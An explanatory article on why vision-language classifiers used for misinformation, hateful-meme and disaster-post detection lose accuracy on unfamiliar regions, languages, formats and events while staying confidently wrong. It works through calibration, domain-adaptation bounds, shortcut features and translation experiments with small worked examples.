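# How vision-language classifiers fail on unfamiliar regions, formats and events

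## What these classifiers do and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Vision-language classifiers are machine-learning systems that assign a label to an image or video together with its text. Social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. Researchers also build them to help fact-checkers with suspicious pictures and relief organisations with disaster reports. Developers usually test a classifier on posts that resemble its training data. In use, it must also label posts from other countries, in other formats, and about events that happened after training ended. Researchers study how much accuracy the classifier then loses, why, and whether its confidence scores can be used to detect the loss.

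### Three tasks

*The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fake-news detection, illustrates a contradiction between image and text with a video of calm weather whose caption announces a "Category 5 hurricane". The correct label is "misleading". Many real cases are harder because nothing in the post reveals the falsehood. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which presents a Nepali-English benchmark, defines out-of-context misinformation as an authentic picture with a caption that displaces it from its original context. If the caption on a genuine flood photograph names the wrong city, the image and text still agree, and detecting the error requires outside knowledge of the photograph's origin. Out-of-context misinformation is the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle, according to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026).

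The usual illustration for hateful memes, from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), puts the words "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. The words and the photograph are each harmless, but together they insult someone. Replacing the skunk with roses removes the insult. Kiela and colleagues built swaps of this sort into their dataset so that a classifier could not succeed by looking at the text or the image alone. The skunk meme is mean but not hateful under their definition, which requires an attack on people based on a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or disability. Mocking a celebrity for other reasons and attacking a terrorist group don't count as hateful either, so the label can depend on knowing who is in the picture.

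*Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response* (Ofli, Alam and Imran, 2020) gives an example of a disaster report, a tweet about a 6.1-magnitude earthquake in southern Mexico. The attached photograph shows the destruction, which the text does not describe. A classifier has to label the post "informative", meaning useful for humanitarian aid, and then identify the kind of information it holds, such as damaged infrastructure or a rescue effort. The tweet belongs to a collection from seven natural disasters of 2017, which Alam, Ofli and Imran published in *CrisisMMD* (2018) with labels from paid annotators. The annotators' instructions excluded pictures of banners, logos and cartoons from the informative class.

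### Three kinds of system

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gave its name to a family of models with two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on paired images and texts pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together. To classify an image, a developer writes a short description of each possible label. The model embeds the image as a vector $v$ and each description as a vector $t_k$, scales all of them to length one, and computes the products $v^\top t_k$, which equal the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A softmax function then converts these similarities into probabilities, as Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, set out:

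$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(v^\top t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v^\top t_j/\tau)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that the model learns in training. A small $\tau$ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose an image has similarity 0.26 to "a photo of a damaged building" and 0.24 to "a photo of an intact building". With $\tau = 0.01$, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Researchers call this use zero-shot because the developer needs no labelled examples. One-shot use supplies a single example, or in some studies one per label. To detect misleading news, the developer can instead compare an image with its own caption and flag the post when the similarity is low. This would probably flag the hurricane video but would be unlikely to flag the flood photograph with the wrong city.

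A fusion classifier does need labelled posts. Ofli and colleagues passed each tweet's photograph through an image network that already recognised everyday objects, and took the numbers from its second-to-last layer. A separate text network turned the words into another list of numbers. They joined the two lists, fed the result through further layers, and ended with a softmax over the disaster categories. During training, an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the annotators' labels. A simpler design, late fusion, scores text and image separately and averages the scores. It struggles with the skunk meme because if the sentence and the photograph each score as harmless, so does their average.

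Generative vision-language models (VLMs) are the models behind chatbots that accept pictures. (A VLM is any model trained on images paired with text that can process both together, so CLIP counts as one too.) The developer supplies the image, the text and a written instruction, and the model generates an answer word by word. *MERIT* (2025), a system for detecting misinformation, uses an instruction of this kind: it asks whether the image shows the specific event in a headline, and requests a verdict of true, partial or false, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation. A confidence figure obtained this way is simply more generated text. The alternative is to read the confidence off the network's internal scores for the possible answers. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, take the scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ that a small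 VLM gives to the two answers and compute

$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{no}})+\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}$$

which is the softmax again, with two labels. The two methods need not agree, so it matters which of them a study used when it reports a model's "confidence".

### What makes an input unfamiliar

Let $x$ be a post, including its image and text, and let $y$ be its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution $P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x)$. Distribution shift occurs when the posts a classifier receives in use follow a different distribution. Data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

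In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. An unfamiliar format is the clearest case. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading post about public health and a screenshot of the same post with a computer's menu bar along the top. The claim is equally false in both, but the pixels differ, and a system can fail to match them. (In a third version, two small changes of wording make the headline true, so a system that ignores small differences will get it wrong.) Datasets can also have a covariate shift built into them. Many collections of fact-checked images take their true examples from news outlets, and *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) warns that news photographs and captions may differ too much in content, resolution and style from the misinformation that circulates online. A change in $P(x)$ may be enough to make a classifier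 fail if it relied on a shortcut feature, such as a broadcaster's logo, that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it.

Label shift is a change in the frequency of each label, $P(y)$, while the distribution of posts within each label, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. A new event can cause it. In most of the disasters in Alam and colleagues' dataset, annotators marked about 25% to 35% of the tweet texts as not informative, but for the Sri Lanka floods they marked around 60%. Suppose a classifier trained on events where 70% of posts were informative gives a post a 0.80 probability of being informative. The starting odds were 7 to 3, and the post's content raised them to 4 to 1, a factor of about 1.7. At an event where only 40% of posts are informative, the starting odds are 2 to 3, and the same factor gives odds of about 1.14 to 1, or a probability of 0.53. A classifier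 that still outputs 0.80 is overconfident, even though it weighs the post's content correctly.

Concept shift changes $P(y\mid x)$ itself, so the same post deserves a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen where classes depend on a frame of reference. Hatefulness is such a class. For example, a meme might set a picture of an owl beside the name of a religious group. An annotator in the United States may take it as a compliment, since owls stand for wisdom there. The Hindi word for owl also means a fool, so an annotator in northern India may think the meme calls the whole group stupid. Kiela and colleagues' definition of hate speech includes statements of inferiority about a religious group. Their source memes were in English and came from public groups within the United States. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) similarly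 notes that, in text moderation, which comments count as contested depends on the people who rated them and need not carry over to other communities.

These kinds of shift usually occur together in real posts. A meme from an unfamiliar country will usually show different faces and a different script and also require different judgments, and a new disaster changes both the scenery and how often each label occurs. The distinction still matters when fixing a classifier. A developer can discover a covariate shift by looking at unlabelled posts, but however many they collect, they need someone who knows the culture to label the owl as an insult.

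A further difficulty with VLMs is that outsiders often cannot tell what is unfamiliar to them. Anyone with a fusion classifier's labelled posts can check whether they include a given country or disaster, but Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues describe the data behind CLIP-style models as inaccessible, and the makers of many generative models do not publish theirs either. Events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, are among the few inputs that are certain to be unfamiliar.

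### How to score a classifier

The table below shows ten invented verdicts on news posts. Confidence is the probability the classifier assigned to its verdict, so with two labels it is never below 0.5.

| Post | Verdict | Correct label | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accurate | accurate | 0.97 | yes |
| 2 | accurate | misleading | 0.94 | no |
| 3 | accurate | accurate | 0.91 | yes |
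| 4 | misleading | misleading | 0.86 | yes |
| 5 | accurate | misleading | 0.82 | no |
| 6 | accurate | accurate | 0.78 | yes |
| 7 | misleading | misleading | 0.74 | yes |
| 8 | misleading | accurate | 0.66 | no |
| 9 | accurate | accurate | 0.62 | yes |
| 10 | misleading | accurate | 0.55 | no |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 6 out of 10. The F1 score for a label combines precision, the share of posts given the label that deserved it, and recall, the share of posts deserving the label that received it. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. For "misleading", precision and recall are both 2 out of 4, so F1 is 0.50. For "accurate", both are 4 out of 6, so F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.58, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

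Accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly equal in this table, but they can differ widely on an imbalanced test set. The test set that Ofli and colleagues used for humanitarian categories has 955 posts, of which only 9 belong to "affected individuals", a category that merges reports of injured, dead, missing and found people. A classifier that put all 9 under "rescue, volunteering or donation effort" and labelled the other 946 posts correctly would have an accuracy of 99.1%, despite missing every report about the people in most need. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.79, the average of 0 for affected individuals, 0.97 for the rescue category (126 correct posts plus the 9 misfiled ones) and 1 for each of the other three categories. Macro-F1 is unstable when a class is this small, because correctly labelling one more of the 9 posts raises the class's recall by 11 percentage points.

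Neither score uses the confidence column. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the verdicts it gives with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains step by step. Sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

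$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With five bins of width 0.2, the ten predictions fall into the top three.

| Confidence bin | Posts | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1–5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6–9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

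The sum is 0.225; a perfectly calibrated classifier would score 0. The figure depends on the bins. Ten bins of width 0.1 give 0.281 for the same predictions, so ECE values from studies with different binning are not strictly comparable. A low ECE also does not mean that a classifier is useful. In Pavlovic's example, a model that always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence, has an ECE of 0 even though it never recognises any other class.

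### Silent failure

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use the term silent failure for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. These errors can go unnoticed because of how organisations use classifiers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, define selective prediction with a threshold $\tau$ (not the temperature above). The system acts on a prediction if its confidence is at least $\tau$ and otherwise abstains, which in moderation usually means passing the case to a person. Large platforms use a similar approach. Meta describes identification as simple in most cases and sends the difficult ones to human reviewers. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) formalises a rule under which new posts skip human inspection if the predicted probability of "harmless"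 passes a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.8, posts 6 to 10 of the ten above go to a moderator, who finds that the classifier wrongly marked two accurate posts, 8 and 10, as misleading. The system handles posts 1 to 5 automatically, so nobody sees that it passed two misleading posts, 2 and 5, as accurate. Judging by the queue, the moderator would conclude that the classifier is too strict, although all its unseen mistakes are too lenient. Retraining on the moderator's corrections could make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining on observed feedback can amplify blind spots in this way.

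A well-calibrated classifier can still make many errors. If it is right on 95% of the posts to which it gives 95% confidence, and the system handles a million such posts automatically, 50,000 of those decisions are wrong.

Some silent failures can be found in other ways. Users can report a post, and an author whose post is removed can appeal, though the author of a misleading post that was wrongly passed has no reason to. Operators can also audit a random sample of the posts that no person reviewed, which is how Pinterest gets most of its labels for automatically passed items. But a small audit can easily miss rare errors. If 10,000 automatically passed posts contain 50 errors and the operator checks 100 posts at random, the chance of finding no errors is about 61%. Platforms with fewer reviewers can check fewer posts. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026)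 relays Meta employees' accounts that moderation teams have been cut to two-thirds or half their former size as AI takes over the work. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional.

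## Why a classifier can be wrong and confident at once

A confidence threshold catches errors only if confidence falls when accuracy does, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Learning theory explains how accuracy can collapse in a new setting and why the softmax may still output values near 1.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

The standard result on accuracy comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that assigns the correct labels. A developer trains a classifier on a source domain $S$ and then uses it in a target domain $T$. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the two domains, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could have produced. With two possible labels, every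 $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the ordinary error rate on familiar posts, which a labelled test set measures.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how differently the two domains distribute their posts, counting only differences that matter to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Take any two of these classifiers and record how often they disagree in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest gap between the two rates that any pair produces. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source posts and 45% of target posts, half the divergence is at least 0.40. A developer can estimate it without labels, by training a model to tell source posts from target posts: the better the model separates them, the larger the divergence. (With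 finite samples the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled posts grows.)

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

The proof uses the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On target posts, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most half the divergence higher in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

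The $\lambda$ term reflects concept shift. Suppose moderators in two countries judge whether the same memes are hateful and disagree on 20% of them. The divergence is zero because the memes are the same. But a classifier gives each meme one label, so it is wrong about every disputed meme in one country or the other, and $\lambda$ is at least 0.20. A classifier that reproduces the first country's labels perfectly has an error rate of 20% in the second.

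Many adaptation methods try to shrink the divergence by training an encoder whose features have the same distribution in both domains, while a classifier on top learns from the source labels. This can't help with the disputed memes, since identical memes get identical features. Alignment can even create a conflict between domains that had none. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But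 label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features, so any classifier that is right on every source input is wrong on every target input. The divergence has fallen to 0, and $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

Differences in label frequency cause a milder version of the same problem. If the features have the same distribution for two disasters, a classifier must mark the same share of posts as informative in both. If the true shares are 70% and 40%, its error rates on the two disasters must add up to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. They then used a popular alignment method to train classifiers on digit images from three datasets. Accuracy on the target digits rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, even though accuracy on the source digits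 kept improving.

### Shortcut features and the causes of a label

A classifier can have similar trouble even when everyone agrees on the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could make reasonably good predictions while having learned little about pneumonia.

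Short videos offer a similar opportunity, which Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection*, illustrate with logos. In political news a logo often marks official media, but in health advertising real and fake videos alike carry product logos. A simple causal diagram for this case is

$$\text{content } C \;\rightarrow\; \text{label } Y \;\rightarrow\; \text{logo } L \;\leftarrow\; \text{domain } E$$

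An arrow means that one thing influences another. The content $C$, meaning what the video asserts and how that compares with the facts, determines whether the label $Y$ is real or fake. The label partly determines the logo $L$, not the reverse, because broadcasters put logos on their genuine reports. The domain $E$ controls how strong that link is. A classifier that relies on $C$ can therefore work in any domain, while one that relies on $L$ works only where logos appear on real videos and not on fake ones.

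The diagram simplifies one in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021), which uses lung cancer as its example. Smoking causes the disease, and signs of infection on a chest X-ray are an effect that looks the same in every hospital. Marks that technicians put on the X-rays correspond to the logo. Smoking may be more common among one hospital's patients than another's, but this does no harm because its influence on cancer stays the same. Wald and colleagues say that a feature contains a spurious correlation if the probability of the label given that feature depends on the domain. *CAMO* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains a related graph for disaster posts, in which backgrounds and writing style vary with the domain.

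These graphs have no direct arrow from $E$ to $Y$. Adding one would represent concept shift, as when an owl is an insult in one country but not in another. Methods that search for stable features assume there is no such arrow, so they address shortcuts but not cultural disagreement.

Training does not favour $C$ over $L$ when both predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched. A test set split off at random from the training data would not reveal this shortcut, because it contains the same correlations. Collecting more data from the same places may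 not help either. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### The logo example in numbers

Suppose that in political news a logo appears on 90% of real videos and 10% of fake ones, and that half of all videos are real. (The frequencies here are invented.) A classifier that uses only the logo learns, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{logo}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 0.5} = 0.9$$

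and by the same calculation a video without a logo is fake with probability 0.9. The classifier labels videos with a logo "real" and the rest "fake", always with 90% confidence. The developer then applies it to health advertising, where half the videos are again real but logos appear on 95% of both classes. For 1,000 videos in each domain, the counts are as follows.

| Domain | Real, logo | Real, no logo | Fake, logo | Fake, no logo | Accuracy | Confidence |
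|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political news | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| Health advertising | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 | 50% | 90% |

The classifier correctly labels 450 real and 450 fake political videos. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its expected calibration error is 0. On health videos, it correctly labels 475 real and 25 fake ones, which is no better than chance. A health video with a logo has a 0.5 probability of being real, but the classifier still outputs 0.9, so its calibration error is 0.40. Good calibration on familiar data therefore does not prevent overconfidence on health videos.

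A confidence threshold doesn't help. At a cut-off of 0.8, the system sends no videos to moderators and passes 475 of the 500 fake health videos as real. At 0.95, it sends every video in both domains to moderators.

Checking calibration separately in several domains would expose the problem. In an example from Wald and colleagues, a classifier assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose link to illness varies between hospitals. Wald and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed data, a linear classifier gives spurious features no weight if it is calibrated in every training domain and there are more than twice as many domains as spurious features (barring coincidences in how the domains vary). This condition is hard to meet for video, which has many potentially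 spurious features.

The separate checks on political and health videos matter because pooling them can hide errors in both. If the developer retrained the classifier on the two kinds together, it would give a video with a logo a probability of 925/1,450, or about 0.64, of being real. This is correct for the pool but too low for political videos and too high for health videos.

### Confidence far from the training data

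The classifier got the health videos wrong because they contained a familiar cue. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common kind of network can also be highly confident about very strange inputs with no familiar cues.

A ReLU is a function inside a network that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, every label's score before the softmax is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input $x$ is scaled by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels tie for the fastest rate, the leading score's margin over the others grows without limit,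 and that label's softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if two labels start with equal scores and one gains a point on the other for each unit of $\alpha$, its probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network's scores are piecewise linear in this sense. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers qualify, as do average and max pooling, provided that the activations are ReLUs or the closely related leaky ReLUs.
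- In no region do two labels' scores have exactly the same linear part. Hein and colleagues consider this very mild.
- The result holds for almost every starting input $x$, with exceptions that have zero volume.
- Inputs can grow without limit.

Real images violate the last condition because pixel brightness is bounded, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover the transformer networks behind most current VLMs, whose attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. In CLIP-style models, the similarities are bounded, but a small temperature can still turn a slightly higher similarity into a probability near 1. A softmax also always divides a total probability of 1 among the labels that the developer supplied, so it cannot indicate that an image fits none of them unless "none of these" is one of the labels.

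The theorem proves that high confidence on strange inputs is possible, but how often it occurs on real images has to be measured. Hein and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on familiar test images, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.74 on pictures of classrooms. With ten classes, a completely uncertain classifier would have a confidence of 0.10. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but not by enough to filter them out well. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

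Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, does not remove the effect, since a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division. The softmax is not the only cause. Hein and colleagues prove that in radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, confidence far from the data approaches an even split among the labels. They also trained ordinary networks to be uncertain about random noise, which reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. Its confidence on images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, stayed at 0.76. Unfamiliar social media posts probably resemble this harder case, because they are ordinary photographs with unfamiliar contents.

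### What broad pretraining changes

Current classifiers rarely start from nothing. Developers usually take a model that someone has already trained on a large and varied collection, and then either use it as it is or fine-tune it, meaning that they continue training on labelled examples of the task. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work out what this can achieve in a simple case, logistic regression. Suppose that the fine-tuning examples vary only in some directions, which form a subspace $W$ of all possible inputs. Fine-tuning from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

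$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

$w^*$ depends only on the fine-tuning data, and the other term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. Pretraining therefore affects only how the model treats variation that the fine-tuning data lack. If all the fine-tuning photographs were taken by day, pretraining can determine how the model classifies photographs taken at night. But if 90% of the cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the data cover every combination of animal and setting, and the model learns the same reliance on setting whatever its initial weights.

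Experiments with larger networks gave similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on familiar images. Pretraining helped substantially when the new images were upside down or had an unseen tint. It gave almost no advantage when a tint was no longer correlated with the label, or when the labels changed in frequency. The logo example resembles the case of the correlated tint, since the political videos already include fakes with logos. Better data helped with such biases. For classifying hair colour in portraits, fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced examples gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on the entire original dataset.

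Varied pretraining closes only part of the accuracy gap, even when just the appearance of the images is unfamiliar. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and tested them on sketches. Models trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of the sketches correctly. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Models that had also trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%. Training on a variety of other styles did not lead to successful generalisation to very crude line drawings.

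A classifier cannot learn from its training data whether a later event happened. Suppose a photograph of a collapsed bridge has a caption saying that the collapse happened last night in a named city. Pretraining may help the model recognise a bridge, or even the city, and the model can learn which kinds of claim are usually false. But if its training ended months ago, its weights are the same whether or not the caption is true. Without outside information, it therefore gives the same verdict with the same confidence in both cases, and is wrong in one of them.

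*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps models to look such facts up, using images published between April 2024 and May 2025. Without search, twelve models correctly identified the person, place or event in 12% to 28% of the news images. GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 27% alone, 25% with text search and 42% with a tool that could also search by image. The scores are low partly because the test excluded questions that half of a small group of leading models could answer, so the comparison with and without image search is more informative than the scores themselves.

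A generative model could in principle signal that it knows nothing about an event, but the evidence suggests that models do this unreliably. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) allowed models to answer "Unknown" when judging claims. GPT-4o (2024) did so for 4% of claims about established facts and 32% of claims about news events, so it did signal some of its ignorance. Across the event claims, though, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth was about zero. The cutoff date a model reports for its own knowledge is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models may state an overly cautious date and still invent details of much later events. Models may also answer from old facts; *MINED* (2025), a test of time-sensitive knowledge in multimodal models, found that a significant portion of answers were outdated or irrelevant.

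### How large the loss will be

Theory does not settle how much accuracy a given classifier will lose, and in the logo example the Ben-David bound is too loose to help. A classifier that uses only the logo has four possible rules: logos mean real, logos mean fake, everything is real, or everything is fake. The source error is 0.10. Logos appear on 50% of the political videos and 95% of the health videos, so half the divergence is 0.45. The best joint rule is "logos mean real", with errors of 0.10 on the source and 0.50 on the target, so $\lambda$ is 0.60. The bound on the target error is the sum of these three terms, 1.15, but no error rate can exceed 1, and the actual error is 0.50.

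Ben-David and colleagues explain that an absolute bound would need strong assumptions about how the two domains are related, which they chose not to make. Their bound is relative to $\lambda$, which depends on target labels that the developer usually lacks. Later theory has not removed this obstacle. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that such bounds inevitably contain a term that cannot be estimated, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that there is no guarantee when the best joint classifier has a large error.

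With 400 randomly chosen, labelled posts from the new domain, a developer can usually estimate a classifier's accuracy there to within about 5 percentage points. For a breaking news event, however, reliable labels may not exist until after the misleading posts have spread.

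## Experiments that change only the language or the wording

A post from another country usually differs from a classifier's training data in language, scenery and subject at once, so researchers cannot tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. Some therefore change one factor at a time. They translate or reword the text, keep the correct label the same, and compare the classifier's predictions before and after.

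### Translating the claim or the evidence

Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, changed only the language in a test of fact-checking with images. They used MOCHEG, an English dataset that pairs claims with written evidence and pictures, and in which the classifier must answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They used Google's translation service to translate the claims and the evidence into four languages with plenty of text online (Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese and Japanese) and four with little (Javanese, Welsh, Māori and Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia). Including English, the claim and the evidence can each be in any of nine languages, which gives 81 pairings. All 81, together called MOCHEG-XL, contain the same 2,442 test claims with the same images and labels.

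They tested three small open models without training them on the task: Qwen3-VL 4B (2025), Gemma 4 E2B (2026) and LFM2-VL 3B (2025). They chose small models because fact-checking organisations with little computing power can run them locally. The table shows percentage accuracy when either the evidence or the claim is in the language on the left and the other is in English.

| Language | Qwen3-VL: evidence | Qwen3-VL: claim | Gemma 4: evidence | Gemma 4: claim | LFM2-VL: evidence | LFM2-VL: claim |
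|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.0 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Spanish | 53.6 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Russian | 53.0 | 54.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 39.7 | 43.0 |
| Vietnamese | 51.7 | 54.1 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Japanese | 51.8 | 54.5 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Javanese | 47.7 | 48.3 | 39.7 | 44.1 | 32.4 | 39.6 |
| Welsh | 43.2 | 46.4 | 37.1 | 41.7 | 31.9 | 38.7 |
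| Māori | 38.7 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 39.2 |
| Tigrinya | 37.0 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 43.2 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

The English scores are already low. The three labels are about equally common, so a classifier that always answered "refuted" would be right 33.8% of the time. Qwen3-VL scores only 21 points above that baseline in English, and it drops 18 points when the evidence is in Tigrinya and 7 when it is in Javanese. Gemma 4 scores 14 points above the baseline in English and drops 13 with Tigrinya evidence but only 3 with Vietnamese. LFM2-VL scores 13 points above the baseline in English and drops 12 with Vietnamese evidence, so a particular small model can do badly in a language that has plenty of text online.

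For every model and language in the table, translating the evidence lowers performance more than translating the claim. Trieu and colleagues attribute this to the evidence being longer and containing the facts that decide the verdict. Suppose a claim says that a bridge in a named city collapsed last night, and the evidence is a long report that dates the collapse to 2019. A model might need to recognise only the city and the word for "bridge" in the claim, but it has to understand the report to find the date.

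The claim's language still matters. With English evidence, a Tigrinya claim lowers Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 15 points, nearly as much as the 18 points for Tigrinya evidence. Trieu and colleagues write that the claim language stops mattering once the evidence is in a low-resource language. With Tigrinya evidence, Qwen3-VL's accuracy does stay between 33% and 37% whatever the claim's language, but it is so close to chance that it has little room to fall.

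They also report that low-resource languages get no benefit from having the claim and the evidence in the same language, but their figures for Gemma 4 contradict this. For each of the four low-resource evidence languages, Gemma 4 was most accurate when the claim was in that language too. With Welsh evidence, for instance, it scored 38.1% on Welsh claims and 37.1% on English ones. A shared language probably lets a model match names and phrases that it does not fully understand. This matters to local fact-checkers, who often compare a rumour with reports in the same language.

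### Poor reading or poor translation

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the translations. If a translation dropped or reversed a key fact, the original label may no longer be correct, and a reasonable verdict could be scored as an error. Trieu and colleagues used two language models to score how well the translations preserved the meaning, from 0 to 100. Scores from one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini (2026), averaged 90 for the Japanese evidence and 77 for the Māori evidence. Qwen3-VL's accuracy with English claims was also lower on the Māori evidence, at 39% compared with 52% on the Japanese evidence.

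The scores may also be too high, because the judges are weaker in these languages. On hard translations into or out of Tigrinya, *M-GATE* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 Mini 0.74 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) 0.86. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026) tested whether models can write numbers, dates and prices as Tigrinya words. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) got 65 of 100 examples right and GPT-5.2 (2025) got 17. A judge with this weakness could easily miss a wrong date or figure, the kind of detail that decides a fact-check.

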